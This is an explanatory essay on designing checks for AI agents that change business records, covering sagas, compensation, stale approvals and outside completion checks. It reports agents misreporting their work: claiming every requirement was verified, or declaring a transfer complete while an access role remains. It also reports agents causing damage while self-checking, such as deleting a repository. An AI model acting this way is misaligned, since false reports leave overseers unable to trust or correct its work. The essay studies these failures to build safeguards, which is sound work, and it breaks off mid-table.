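Agents sometimes delete things that people still need, so a company may require a person to approve each removal. The approver might know that Dana's holiday cover has another week to run. But if the agent grants the new role first and the approver takes two working days to answer, the overlap lasts at least 16 hours instead of one and costs at least $32 in the worked example. If the approver never answers, the overlap may last until the next access review.

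The company can avoid this by requesting approval for the whole transfer before the agent changes anything. Dana starts her new job later, but until then she continues in her old one with the right access. If the new role can't wait, the company can set the old one to expire on a fixed date unless the approver extends it. Automatic expiry is suitable for a role, which an administrator can restore in a minute, but not for a customer's files if they would be permanently deleted.

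An approval can also go out of date. On Tuesday a manager approves ending AP-31. On Wednesday a colleague falls ill, and the company extends Dana's cover. On Thursday the agent ends AP-31 based on Tuesday's approval, which leaves the accounting team without an approver.

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studied this problem in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a program that assigns computing jobs. Depending on the system, 3.4% to 24.7% of actions that were acceptable when checked had become unacceptable eight simulation steps later. A step isn't a fixed length of time, so these figures can't predict how often a two-day approval goes stale in an office. A faster decision doesn't always help, either. In the sensor network, checking again after one step gave a different verdict on the proposed action almost as often as checking after eight.

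One remedy is to tie each approval to the facts behind it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment for invoice 4711, whose approval becomes invalid if the company blocks the supplier afterward. Each approval also works only once, so a retry or a second agent can't use it again.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in more detail. When someone approves an action, a control program records the facts, policy version and approver's authority that the decision depended on. If any of these changes, the approval lapses, even if the old value later returns. The program checks the approval again immediately before the action. In the paper's example, an agent authorized to approve insurance claims below $5,000 approves one for $4,800. A new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200, so the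 program holds the payment until a senior employee has reviewed it.

The evaluation replayed 42 scripted cases, 27 with a problem and 15 without. It compared the method with a system that checked each action only once.

| Result | Checked once | Tied to current facts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that should have been stopped but took effect | 15 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| Proposed actions sent to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |
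| Problem-free cases held unnecessarily | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The one remaining harmful action was valid when the program released it, but the facts changed before the outside system finished, and the program then had to compensate for it. The unnecessary hold involved a payment whose amount had changed but stayed within the same approval limit.

These figures show that the method works as designed, but they don't measure how much harm it would prevent in a real company. Bhadane and colleagues wrote both the rules and the cases, used no live agent, and chose a comparison system that couldn't detect later changes. They acknowledge that a simpler system that checked the current policy just before each action could catch many of the same problems. The method prevented 14 errors with nine extra reviews, but more than half of the proposed actions in this test were ones it should have stopped.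 In a company where most actions are sound, people would do more reviews per error prevented.

The number of reviews also depends on which facts the system tracks. In five further cases with many irrelevant changes, a version that reacted to every change made 74 new decisions and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily. The version that tracked only the relevant facts did neither. For AP-31, the relevant facts include the dates of Dana's holiday cover and the number of other approvers, but not her phone number. If the company doesn't track the cover dates, Tuesday's approval will still look valid on Thursday.

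## Sagas and compensating transactions

Suppose the approval to end AP-31 lapses after the agent has granted Dana her new role. The transfer is now partly done across three systems, and no single database can roll it back. The company can either finish the transfer or undo the completed steps. Engineers usually organise this choice as a saga. A saga handles failed removals well, but it doesn't protect against a removal that the agent never attempts.

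### How a saga works

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed the idea for databases. A transaction that runs for hours holds on to parts of the database all that time, and shorter transactions have to wait for it. They suggested splitting the long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, T1 to Tn, with other work free to run in between. Each step commits separately, and a compensating transaction, C1 for T1 and so on, can reverse its business effect. The system guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step runs,

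T1, T2, …, Tn,

or a step fails after the first j have committed, and the system compensates those j steps in reverse order:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

The failed step needs no compensation because its own database discards its partial changes.

Dana's transfer has six steps in this version, in which the company adds her new role first.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant Dana the purchasing role | End that role |
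| 2 | Give her 12 open invoices to Lee | Give the same 12 back to Dana |
| 3 | Give her 3 waiting invoices to Priya | Give the same 3 back to Dana |
| 4 | Take Dana off the approval queue | Put her back on it |
| 5 | End approver role RA-114 | Create an equivalent role |
| 6 | End approver role AP-31 | None needed, because no later step can fail |

Undoing the steps in reverse order ensures that someone with the right role always holds the waiting invoices. Priya receives them before Dana loses the RA-114 role, and in a rollback Dana regains the role before the invoices return to her.

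### A revocation that fails

In the first run, the accounting team is closing the month and has locked AP-31.

```
09:00  BEGIN  transfer Dana to purchasing
09:01  T1  grant purchasing role             ok, created PU-52
09:02  T2  give 12 open invoices to Lee      ok
09:03  T3  give 3 waiting invoices to Priya  ok
09:04  T4  take Dana off approval queue      ok
09:05  T5  end RA-114                        ok
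09:06  T6  end AP-31                         ERROR: record locked
09:07  C5  restore Dana's approver role      ok, created RA-351
09:08  C4  put Dana back on approval queue   ok
09:09  C3  give 3 waiting invoices to Dana   ok
09:10  C2  give 12 open invoices to Dana     ok
09:11  C1  end PU-52                         ok
09:11  CLOSE  compensated
```

Dana has her old job back and can't raise orders. Her manager learns that the transfer failed and can try again after the month closes.

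Compensation doesn't restore the past exactly. Dana's approver role has a new number, so a later attempt to end RA-114 would miss RA-351. She also held the purchasing role for ten minutes, and an order she raised at 09:08 would still exist after the role was gone. arc42, a guide to software architecture, notes that audit records and any intermediate states that others have already seen remain after compensation.

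When a step fails, the system can undo the completed steps (backward recovery) or retry the failed step and continue (forward recovery). Forward recovery suits many removals because they are safe to repeat. Microsoft's guide to sagas divides the steps into three classes, which show where the system should switch from backward to forward recovery.

| Class | Meaning | Example in Dana's transfer |
|---|---|---|
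| Compensable | The system can undo the step if a later one fails | Giving invoices to Lee and Priya |
| Pivot | Once this step succeeds, the saga has to run to the end | Granting the purchasing role |
| Retryable | The step comes after the pivot, and the system can safely repeat it until it succeeds | Ending RA-114 and AP-31, clearing the queue |

To use these classes, the company would move the invoices before granting the role. A pivot can be either an irreversible step or the last step that the system can undo. The company might choose the grant as the pivot because Dana starts her new work as soon as she has the role, and cancelling her new job because of a locked record would make little sense.

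However, Dana holds both kinds of access while the system keeps retrying. The company should therefore check for locks and missing permissions before the pivot, and pass the job to a person if the retries run past a deadline.

### A revocation that the agent never attempts

In the second run, the agent chooses its own steps. It finds RA-114 but never looks in the accounting package, so it misses AP-31.

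```
09:00  BEGIN  transfer Dana to purchasing
09:01  T1  grant purchasing role             ok, created PU-52
09:02  T2  give 12 open invoices to Lee      ok
09:03  T3  give 3 waiting invoices to Priya  ok
09:04  T4  take Dana off approval queue      ok
09:05  T5  end RA-114                        ok
09:06  agent reports that the transfer is complete
09:06  CLOSE  completed
```

Every call succeeded, so no compensation started and the log records a success. The saga's guarantee held because every transaction in it ran to completion, but revoking AP-31 was never one of those transactions. As a result, Dana can now both order from a supplier and approve the payment.

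The locked record did less harm than the forgotten one. It delayed Dana's move, but she had access for only one job, and her manager had an error to investigate.

In a classical saga, a developer writes the steps in code. Red Hat describes a controller that compares the result of each step with the saga's definition and then starts the next one. If the definition included AP-31, the controller would make the call itself. An agent that chooses its own steps can leave one out, and its log won't show that the step is missing.

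Fixed steps don't rule out omissions either. A developer who knows only about the access-management system could write a transfer saga that leaves out the accounting package. That saga would miss every holiday-cover role, but once someone found the mistake, one correction would fix all later transfers. An agent, by contrast, may remember AP-31 during one transfer and forget a similar role during the next.

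### A coordinator that holds the required steps

The company can keep the agent but have a separate program, the coordinator, decide when the saga is complete. The coordinator holds the list of required changes and closes the saga only when the log contains all of them. The list comes from the search of Dana's existing records and the process owner's decisions about each one.

```
required = one grant for each new role
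         + one handover for each record marked "changes"
         + one removal for each record marked "ends"
```

when the agent asks to close the saga:
    missing = required − completed
    if missing is empty:    close as completed
    else if time remains:   return missing to the agent
    else:                   compensate and alert the process owner
```

Dana's list has 19 entries: one grant, 15 invoices to hand over and three removals. In the run where the agent missed AP-31, the coordinator would find 18 of them in the log and send the agent back to end the role. A log entry shows only that a call succeeded, so the company still has to test the end state.

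The list makes the agent less flexible. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) makes the same criticism of established workflow systems such as AWS Step Functions and Azure Logic Apps, whose predefined steps adapt poorly to unexpected events. For example, AP-31 might expire while the transfer is running. The agent would be right not to revoke it, but a coordinator that waits for the revoke call would never close the saga.

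The coordinator can give the agent more freedom by listing what must be gone and letting the agent choose the method. The agent could then end AP-31 directly, let it expire, or use a new tool that removes all of a person's approval rights in the accounting package. It could also reorder any steps that don't depend on one another.

But the agent shouldn't be able to delete an entry from the list, or it could leave AP-31 in place by declaring the removal unnecessary. Only the process owner should grant exceptions. If the agent finds another old role during the transfer, it can propose a new entry for the owner to approve.

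### Undoing an addition is a removal

Compensation swaps the two halves of a change. If a step with add list A and delete list D has turned the state S into S′, its compensation has to delete A and add D:

S″ = (S′ − A) ∪ D.

This returns the original state S only if everything in A was false beforehand, everything in D was true, and nobody changed the same records in between. If Dana already held the purchasing role for a temporary project, the grant would add nothing, and a compensation that ended that role would take away access she had before the transfer began. The log should therefore record what each step actually changed, as it does by naming PU-52.

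An agent that tends to add new records and forget to remove old ones may make the same mistake while undoing its work. In the run with the locked record, it would give Dana back her approver role and her place on the queue, then forget to end PU-52. She could again both order and approve payments, this time when everyone believes the company cancelled the transfer. The support agents that Devanathan and colleagues tested likewise failed to reverse actions after customers corrected a detail.

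A saga needs two lists of postconditions, one for a completed transfer and one for a cancelled one. "Dana holds the purchasing role" belongs on the first list, and "Dana does not hold the purchasing role" belongs on the second, unless she held it before the transfer began. The coordinator should run the compensations from its log rather than rely on the agent to remember them.

### SagaLLM

Chang and Geng brought sagas to groups of agents that plan and act together. Their system sits between an application and the software that runs its agents, such as LangGraph, a library for building them. It has three frameworks:

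- Context management saves facts outside the model that it might forget during a long task, such as booking references and cancellation deadlines.
- Validation uses separate checks on each agent's work and on the information that agents pass to one another.
- The transaction framework records each step with its compensation and decides what to undo after a failure.

The transaction framework keeps three kinds of state. Application state holds the business data, such as bookings. Operation state holds each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with what the system would need to reverse that step. Dependency state is a graph in which an entry (oi, oj, cij) means operation oj depends on operation oi under the condition cij. A hotel booking, for example, might depend on a flight that arrives the same day.

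Chang and Geng describe two levels of recovery. At the operation level, the system reverses the effects of a single failed operation using its saved inputs and outputs. At the workflow level, it follows the dependency graph to find every other operation the failure affects and compensates each one in sequence. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the hotel and the train, then replans only the affected part of the trip.

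SagaLLM can also start compensation when validation fails, even if every tool call has succeeded, which matters for missed removals. A validator that checked whether Dana had lost all approval rights could reject a transfer that left AP-31 active, but one that checked only for her new role would accept it.

The paper's main example shows how easily a list of steps can leave out removals. A traveller flies from San Francisco to Berlin, takes a train to Cologne and flies home. All five steps in the saga are bookings, and cancellations appear only as compensations. That is correct for a new trip, but if the traveller were replacing an earlier one, the saga would also need a step to cancel the old hotel. Checking that every new booking existed wouldn't reveal that this step was missing.

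In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM and four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on planning problems, some of which included sudden disruptions. In one problem, a driver called Pat has to collect two friends from an airport before a wedding, and at 1:00 an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat leave for the airport after 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of completed steps can't undo them reliably, which is a good reason to keep the log of those steps outside the model.

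After Pat's friends get into the car, they have a 40-minute drive to the wedding. Ten minutes have passed when the alert comes, so only the other 30 can triple. If e is the time already spent, r the normal time remaining and m the multiplier, the new total is

e + m × r = 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes.

SagaLLM uses this kind of calculation to adjust the unfinished part of a plan and leave completed steps alone. Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, but they present worked cases and no success rates. None of the cases tests whether the system detects when a plan omits a necessary removal.

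### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that SagaLLM leaves its most delicate choices to prompts. A language model writes the code that carries out the plan, picks the compensation for each tool and works out the inputs it needs. In Dana's transfer, a wrong input could make the compensation end the purchasing role she had before instead of PU-52.

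RAC moves most of this work into ordinary code:

1. A program between the agent and its tools logs each call before running it, then logs the result.
2. If a call fails, RAC tries it again, with pauses between attempts, unless the error looks permanent.
3. If retrying doesn't help, RAC asks a model for another tool that could do the same job.
4. If that fails too, RAC works backward through the log and compensates every completed call.
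5. RAC adds an account of the failure and the rollback to the text the agent reads, and the agent continues from there.

A developer can tell RAC that `cancel_flight` reverses `book_flight`, either in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. The description uses the Model Context Protocol, a common format for describing tools to agents, and gives every agent that uses the tool the same information. If no compensating action is specified in either place, RAC uses a model to find one.

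RAC queried a model in most of the tests, so the criticism of SagaLLM partly applies to RAC as tested. A version with hand-written compensations did equally well on the planning problems where Perera and colleagues compared the two, but those problems seldom required undoing anything.

The tests covered customer service and planning. In the telephone-company part of the customer-service tests, SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of runs and RAC in 99%, but a run also counted as successful if the agent handed the customer over to a human and left no side effects. SagaLLM fully completed only 2% of its runs, compared with 99% for RAC. RAC used 176,000 tokens and SagaLLM used 100,000.

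RAC used far fewer tokens and much less time than SagaLLM on the planning problems. For the wedding problem, SagaLLM needed 250,000 tokens and almost 11 minutes, while RAC needed 10,000 tokens and 15 seconds. Perera and colleagues attribute the difference to SagaLLM's attempt to plan for every possible failure in advance.

They also added three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. Each system tried each problem three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash and three times with GPT-5.4. The table gives the number of successes in that order, so "3, 0" means three with Gemini and none with GPT-5.4.

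| Problem | Plain agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The flight problem is the closest to a missed removal. The agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must cancel the other two. RAC succeeded twice with the weaker model, but no system succeeded with GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucinations. Three attempts are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that neither a stronger model nor a recovery system guarantees the cancellations.

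Compensation can also be excessive. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM in the problem with the permanent breakdown, it went through ten rounds of planning and used five million tokens before it stopped without a solution. In the process, it made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, each of which would have changed a real record in a live system.

The comparison with SagaLLM calls for some caution. SagaLLM's published code didn't run, and Perera and colleagues got no reply when they asked about it, so they repaired it themselves. Their tables also disagree about RAC's results on one of the easier planning problems, with three successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

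Two of RAC's rules could cause trouble in a transfer like Dana's. It always undoes everything, so one locked record would cancel the whole move. If it can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless operations, such as printing a message, have no opposite, and treating each one as an error would disrupt normal work. But if RAC found no compensation for the tool that grants roles, a rollback would restore Dana's approver role and leave PU-52 in place. A company can avoid this by requiring every tool that changes records to have either a listed compensation or a note that none exists.

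RAC starts recovery only when it detects an error. Developers can write prompts to check the log for mistakes in calls that apparently succeeded, but a call the agent never made has no log entry. RAC would therefore not start recovery in the run where the agent forgot AP-31.

### Agents that change the same records

An agent can complete every removal on its list and still leave an old role behind if the list goes out of date while the agent is working. Suppose it reads Dana's roles at 09:00 and spends 30 seconds planning the transfer. Meanwhile, another agent extends her holiday cover by creating a new approver role, AP-44. The first agent ends RA-114 and AP-31 as planned but leaves AP-44 active.

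*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) studies failures of this kind. In one example, a booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and takes several seconds to draft its request. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent, and the booking goes out with the old date even though no component has malfunctioned. Database engineers have long known about similar problems, but a model can take seconds or minutes to act on a record after reading it, which leaves far more time for the record to change.

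Khan defines four such problems precisely enough for a computer to check. An agent may act on outdated information, choose a tool that is no longer available, build on a plan that someone has withdrawn, or have its actions take effect in the wrong order. He uses Verus, a tool that checks mathematical proofs about programs, to prove that particular ways of running agents prevent each problem.

One of these designs uses saga compensation and prevents effects from happening in the wrong order, which is a risk when a system undoes a slow request. Suppose the grant of Dana's purchasing role times out and the coordinator cancels it. If the cancellation arrives before the grant, there is no role to remove, and the delayed grant then gives Dana a role that the log lists as cancelled.

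In 1,000 simulated runs designed to provoke the problem, effects happened in the wrong order every time without the protection and never with it. Khan didn't run this design with live models, but he did test protection against withdrawn plans with three families of models. In the 120 sessions where a supervising agent withdrew its plan, the protected system always prevented other agents' work from relying on that plan, while the unprotected system never did.

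Protection against outdated information would help with AP-44 if the system counted Dana's list of roles among the records the agent had read. One method, which locks those records until the agent finishes, used up to 2.3 times as many tokens in Khan's tests. Another lets everyone continue but restarts the agent if the records have changed, which added about 8% on one type of task and no clear overhead on the others.

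The proofs assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which is often untrue. They also concern the order and timing of actions that agents take, so a run in which the agent never tries to end AP-31 can satisfy all of Khan's rules. The coordinator therefore still needs its list.

### Recovering from visible errors

Current models handle visible errors well. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents in a private copy of GitLab, a system for managing software projects. An agent had to read some files, check the existing issues, create one new issue, write a report and verify the result without damaging anything else. Gupta made tools fail, for example by limiting how often the agent could make changes or hiding the response to a change that had gone through.

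In the latest tests, with or without extra advice, Claude Opus 5.5 finished every task that could be finished, and GPT-6.1 Sol did the same in every run with a known outcome. The tests measure whether an agent can retry and finish, so they provide little evidence about whether it can undo its earlier steps.

Advice sometimes made weaker agents perform worse. In the main experiment, with 1,944 planned runs, Gupta compared a neutral reminder to continue with advice that listed the unfinished steps. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate from 66% to 57% and made no clear difference for two other older models. In all 20 cases where GPT-4o mini succeeded with the reminder but failed with the advice, it had hit a rate limit and made no more tool calls after reading the advice. The advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any required step remained blocked, and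 the agent may have treated a wait of a few seconds as a reason to stop.

A coordinator that sends an agent back to end AP-31 gives it a similar message. The coordinator should tell the agent which removal is missing and whether to try now or wait. The developer should also compare this message with a plain reminder, because Gupta's revised advice, which included what the tools had actually done, raised GPT-4o mini's score from 72 to 82 correct results out of 96.

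In one of Gupta's conditions, the agent lost its permission to change records after making some of its changes, so it couldn't finish. A saga would normally compensate at that point, but without that permission the agent can't reverse its changes either. The coordinator therefore needs its own permission to run compensations, limited to the changes in its log.

### Effects that nobody can undo

A compensating transaction can't fully undo some steps. If the agent e-mails suppliers to say that Priya now approves their invoices, and the company then cancels the transfer, the company can send a correction, but the suppliers have already read the first message. If Dana approves a payment while she holds both roles, removing one of the roles doesn't recover the money. The company has to ask for a refund, which a dishonest recipient may refuse.

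Other compensations work but cost money. SagaLLM can cancel a flight or a hotel room, though the airline may charge a fee and the hotel may have a deadline. Anyone designing a saga to add first and cancel later should include those costs when ordering its steps.

In its guide to compensating transactions, Microsoft advises developers to identify irreversible steps and place them after all critical checks have succeeded. In Dana's transfer, the e-mail to suppliers should go out only after the company has confirmed that Priya has the invoices and Dana has lost her approval rights. Permanent deletions belong at the end for the same reason. The agent can first disable an old account, a step an administrator can reverse, while the coordinator keeps the deletion on its list until the transfer is certain.

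Restoring a saved copy of the records can create new problems. According to the survey *Always-On Agents*, an agent that returns to an earlier checkpoint and repeats its work tends to word its requests slightly differently, so outside systems treat them as new and may send a second payment. Restoring the records can also bring back a permission that someone had already used up or withdrawn. If an administrator restores a copy from before 09:05, Dana's old approver role returns with it. The remedy is to keep a separate record of irreversible actions and reuse their results instead of repeating them.

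Researchers have paid little attention to rollback and recovery. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27, all from 2025 or later, offer any form of rollback. The survey also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's records became corrupted, or what resources it required. The search deliberately included work on rollback, so the low count is unlikely to come from searching in the wrong places.

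The figure of 27 is only an estimate. When a second person classified a sample of the works, the two classifiers agreed on just 11 of the 19 that at least one of them had marked as involving rollback. The count also combines three abilities: restoring an agent's own memory, compensating a partly completed task, and reversing an effect in the outside world. Dana's transfer needs the last two, and according to the survey, reversing outside effects is the rarest. Perera and colleagues do measure the success and cost of recovery, but only after failed tool calls and with three runs per planning problem.

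## Checking the records before the agent reports completion

An agent's log can show that every call succeeded even though Dana still holds an old role. A completion check is code outside the agent that tests the postconditions against the records themselves. The company doesn't treat the transfer as done until all the postconditions hold.

### The algorithm

1. Before the agent starts, copy the relevant records from every system and save the copy as `before`.
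2. Let the agent work until it says it has finished.
3. Suspend the agent's permission to change records, and wait for any jobs it started to end.
4. Have separate code read the same records again from the systems of record, and save them as `after`.
5. Test every postcondition.
6. Compare `before` with `after`, and list any change by the agent that the transfer doesn't explain.
7. If every condition holds and the list is empty, report "done".
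8. If something is wrong and the agent has repairs left, restore its permission, send it the failed conditions and unexplained changes, and go back to step 2.
9. If it has no repairs left, report "incomplete" with a list of everything that is still wrong.

The checking code should be able to read records but not change them. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) explains that if a checker quietly repaired a fault and then recorded a success, nobody could tell from the log whether it had checked the work or finished it. The company would never learn that its agent keeps missing the accounting package.

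Each test in step 5 has three possible results: the condition holds, it fails, or it remains untested because the program couldn't read the records. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes a way to control when agents may stop, treats the third result as a separate verdict. If the accounting package is offline, a poorly written query returns no roles for Dana, which looks the same as a successful removal. An untested condition should therefore prevent the agent from reporting completion, as a failed one does.

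### Dana's transfer, checked twice

In one run, the agent ended RA-114 and reported success without looking in the accounting package. The check tests all 13 postconditions of Dana's transfer.

```
09:06  agent reports that the transfer is complete
09:06  SUSPEND agent's write permission
09:07  CHECK 1
       conditions: 12 hold, 1 fails
       FAILS  no active role assignment in any system
                lets Dana approve payments
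              found AP-31, accounting package, active
       changes by the agent: 18, all expected
09:08  RESTORE write permission, send failed condition to agent
09:09  agent ends AP-31                               ok
09:09  agent reports that the transfer is complete
09:09  SUSPEND agent's write permission
09:10  CHECK 2
       conditions: 13 hold
       changes by the agent: 19, all expected
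09:10  DONE
```

The message to the agent identifies AP-31 and gives its location. That should make the repair easier, because coding agents made far fewer incomplete deletions when they had the exact lines to remove.

If the accounting team has locked AP-31 for the month-end, the agent can't end it however often it tries. After two repairs the check stops and reports:

```
INCOMPLETE
  Dana can still approve payments through AP-31
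  accounting package: record locked
```

Dana's manager now has an accurate report, and the coordinator can retry later or undo the transfer. Without a retry limit, the agent might keep trying indefinitely. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes an airline task in which an agent kept running into the same rejection, never found a permitted alternative, and failed all five attempts.

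### Three ways to test the end state

Dana's 13 conditions are named assertions, each a separate statement about part of the records. They are easy to test, and a failed one shows the agent what to fix. However, they miss any fault that nobody described. *VReAct* (2026) points out this limit in checks written as program logic, though such checks do give the same verdict every time.

An assertion should test a record's contents as well as its existence. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* gives the example of a partly saved invoice. A check that the invoice exists would pass, so the assertion also has to cover its number and amount.

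A second method is to compare the whole final database with an expected state prepared by an expert. Any difference counts as a failure, so this catches both missing removals and unwanted additions. But the expert has to work out the complete expected state beforehand, which is practical for a test with fixed starting records and much harder in a live company. The comparison can also reject correct work. In Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, reviewers found one run marked wrong because a time-zone suffix was missing, and others because the right notifications were stored in a different order.

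The third method compares the records before and after the run. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use it to test agents on copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. A program copies every table at both points and sorts the differences into three groups:

- added = records in `after` but not in `before`
- deleted = records in `before` but not in `after`
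- updated = records with the same identifier but different contents

Each assertion selects one group and specifies which records should be in it and how many. In one task, there are two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one of them in the wrong folder. The agent has to delete the misfiled copy and tag the other, so one assertion checks for a deletion and another for an update. Any change the assertions don't cover reduces the score to zero, unless it is to a field on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. An agent that deleted both copies would therefore score zero.

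For Dana's transfer, the list would look like this:

```
added    role assignment  Dana, purchasing, active       expect 1
updated  role assignment  RA-114 or AP-31, now inactive  expect 2
updated  invoice          owner Dana → Lee               expect 12
updated  invoice          approver Dana → Priya          expect 3
deleted  queue entry      Dana                           expect 1
ignore   time of last update
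```

The second line is essential because a missed removal leaves a record unchanged, so the record never appears among the differences. A program that looked only for unexplained changes would have found 18 expected ones in the first check and reported no problem. However, the second line depends on somebody knowing about AP-31, while the broad assertion about payment approval doesn't.

| Kind of check | What it catches | What it misses or gets wrong |
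|---|---|---|
| Named assertions | Any breach of a written condition, even by a record nobody knew about if the condition is broad | Damage that no condition covers |
| Expected database state | Missing removals and unwanted changes | Rejects valid alternatives and needs a full answer in advance |
| Before-and-after differences | Unexplained additions, edits and deletions | Old records left untouched, unless an assertion expects them to change |

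A company can combine broad assertions, which find what the agent left behind, with a comparison that finds what it damaged. The comparison still can't detect an e-mail to a supplier, or a role that the agent granted and then removed between the two copies. Pysklo and colleagues also give each run its own isolated environment, but in a live company the program has to separate the agent's changes from everybody else's.

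### Why the check must read the system of record

All of these methods fail if the program checks the wrong place. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a computer with a working calendar, notes, reminders and e-mail. One task was to write a briefing on competitors and schedule the follow-up work. An agent running on Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a good briefing, resolved conflicting prices and left out a competitor that was only a rumour. But it put the calendar entries in an .ics file, a calendar exchange format, and the notes in a text file, and created nothing in Apple Calendar or Apple Notes.

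Liang and colleagues checked the calendar itself, so the run failed. A check of the .ics file could have found the right dates and passed the run, even though the user would have opened the calendar and found nothing there.

Two models also attempted versions of the tasks in which the agent only had to describe its changes in text. Scores rose from 59.8 to 66.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59.7 to 64.6 for Qwen3.5-Plus. Much of the rise came from seven cases classed as execution failures, and less came from the 13 cases in which the text looked better than the real state.

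Even an agent that uses the right application may save only part of its work. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent had to import 14 calendar events. The downloaded file contained all 14, but the calendar's storage held only eight. A separate checker read the storage and rejected the result.

In Dana's case, the agent might write "AP-31 ended" in the transfer ticket, but the check has to query the accounting package, because that is where the role lets her approve payments.

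A screenshot is weaker evidence than the stored record. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a checker that compares fresh screenshots with the required result. This can work for software that offers no other access, but Yang and colleagues point out that different records can look identical on a screen. A spreadsheet total looks the same whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number, and other rows may be hidden.

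### Where a language model is needed as a judge

A query can check whether AP-31 is active because its status is stored in a field. Using a language model for this check adds cost and another chance of error. The same is true of counts, dates and owners.

A model is useful for checking conditions that depend on meaning, such as whether an e-mail makes clear to suppliers that Priya now approves their invoices, or whether the agent's closing message matches the records. *MultiVerse* (2026), a set of delegated office tasks, uses code to check facts such as whether the agent sent one reply in an e-mail thread. It uses model judges to read the agent's final message and compare the agent's database changes with a reference solution, allowing for valid alternatives.

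Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested how well code and a model judge could tell whether an agent had enough evidence to finish. He introduced eight kinds of fault into each of 36 questions about simulated data, producing 288 faulty cases. The code accepted none of the faulty cases and all 36 sound ones. The model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the whole trace but accepted 56 faulty cases and held back 18 sound ones.

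Liu designed both the code and the faults, so the code's perfect score doesn't show how it would handle a fault he hadn't foreseen. The judge is also an old model, and the tasks involved answering questions, not changing records. Still, a judge that rejects half of the correct work would send an agent back to change many records that were already right.

### Whether an agent can check itself

A developer could tell the agent to check its own work, since it already has access to the systems, but the agent's main difficulty is knowing what to look for. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs, of which 35 ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. The agents had no acceptance test to run, so they made up their own. An agent that knows only about RA-114 would likewise check only RA-114.

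More frequent checking doesn't necessarily help. Toloka compared GPT-5.5 with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 711 office tasks, with five runs per task. GPT-5.5 read a record back after its last change in 3.2% of the cases where it could have, and the newer models did so in 7% to 10%. Yet the newer models' rates of leaving the database exactly right were 3.7 to 8.7 percentage points lower. Unwanted extra records appeared in 10% to 12% of their runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.5.

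An agent can work out the right answer and still leave the wrong record. In one run, the model correctly calculated a refund of $662 but then paid $697. In another, it escalated a workplace injury report, as policy required, but then closed the case when it should have stayed open.

This comparison doesn't prove that reading records back is useless, because the newer models still skipped it about nine times in ten. For Sol, nearly all of the increase came from logistics tasks. Toloka also ran the two generations months apart and can't rule out hidden changes in the service that delivered the models. It recommends testing a condition that a machine can check and allowing no further changes once that test passes. The suspension in step 3 of the algorithm serves that purpose.

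*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends never letting a model grade its own work, and requiring evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before the agent may exit. The recommendations are based on 310 traces of agents investigating faults in computer systems, using tasks from IT-Bench, a set of tests for IT automation. The researchers classified the errors with MAST, a list of 14 ways in which agents fail. For Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification was 52% more common in failed runs than in successful ones.

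They didn't test that recommendation in these runs. Their article also lists incorrect verification as a fatal error in one place and, since it occurs in successful runs too, as a recoverable one in another. The 52% figure shows that poor checking and failure occur together, but not how many failures an outside check would prevent.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares 17 ways of checking work, using seven coding models. Asking an agent to recheck its finished work changed average success by between −0.5 and +6.2 percentage points, and the versions that rejected the agent's first claim of completion raised costs by 48% to 76%. Having a separate model review the work raised success by 3.9 to 9.5 points and costs by no more than 25%.

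Agents sometimes did damage while checking their own work. One agent had to set up a system that publishes web content from two branches of a code repository. When told to recheck its work, it published test content to both branches and didn't remove it, so the run failed. The same model passed in a run without the extra check. Another agent deleted the repository to prepare for a test and lost a file that the deployment needed. A completion check that can only read records avoids both problems.

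### Trials with and without an outside check

Several trials report success rates with and without a check outside the agent, though none of them measures missed removals in business records.

| Trial | Outside check | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|
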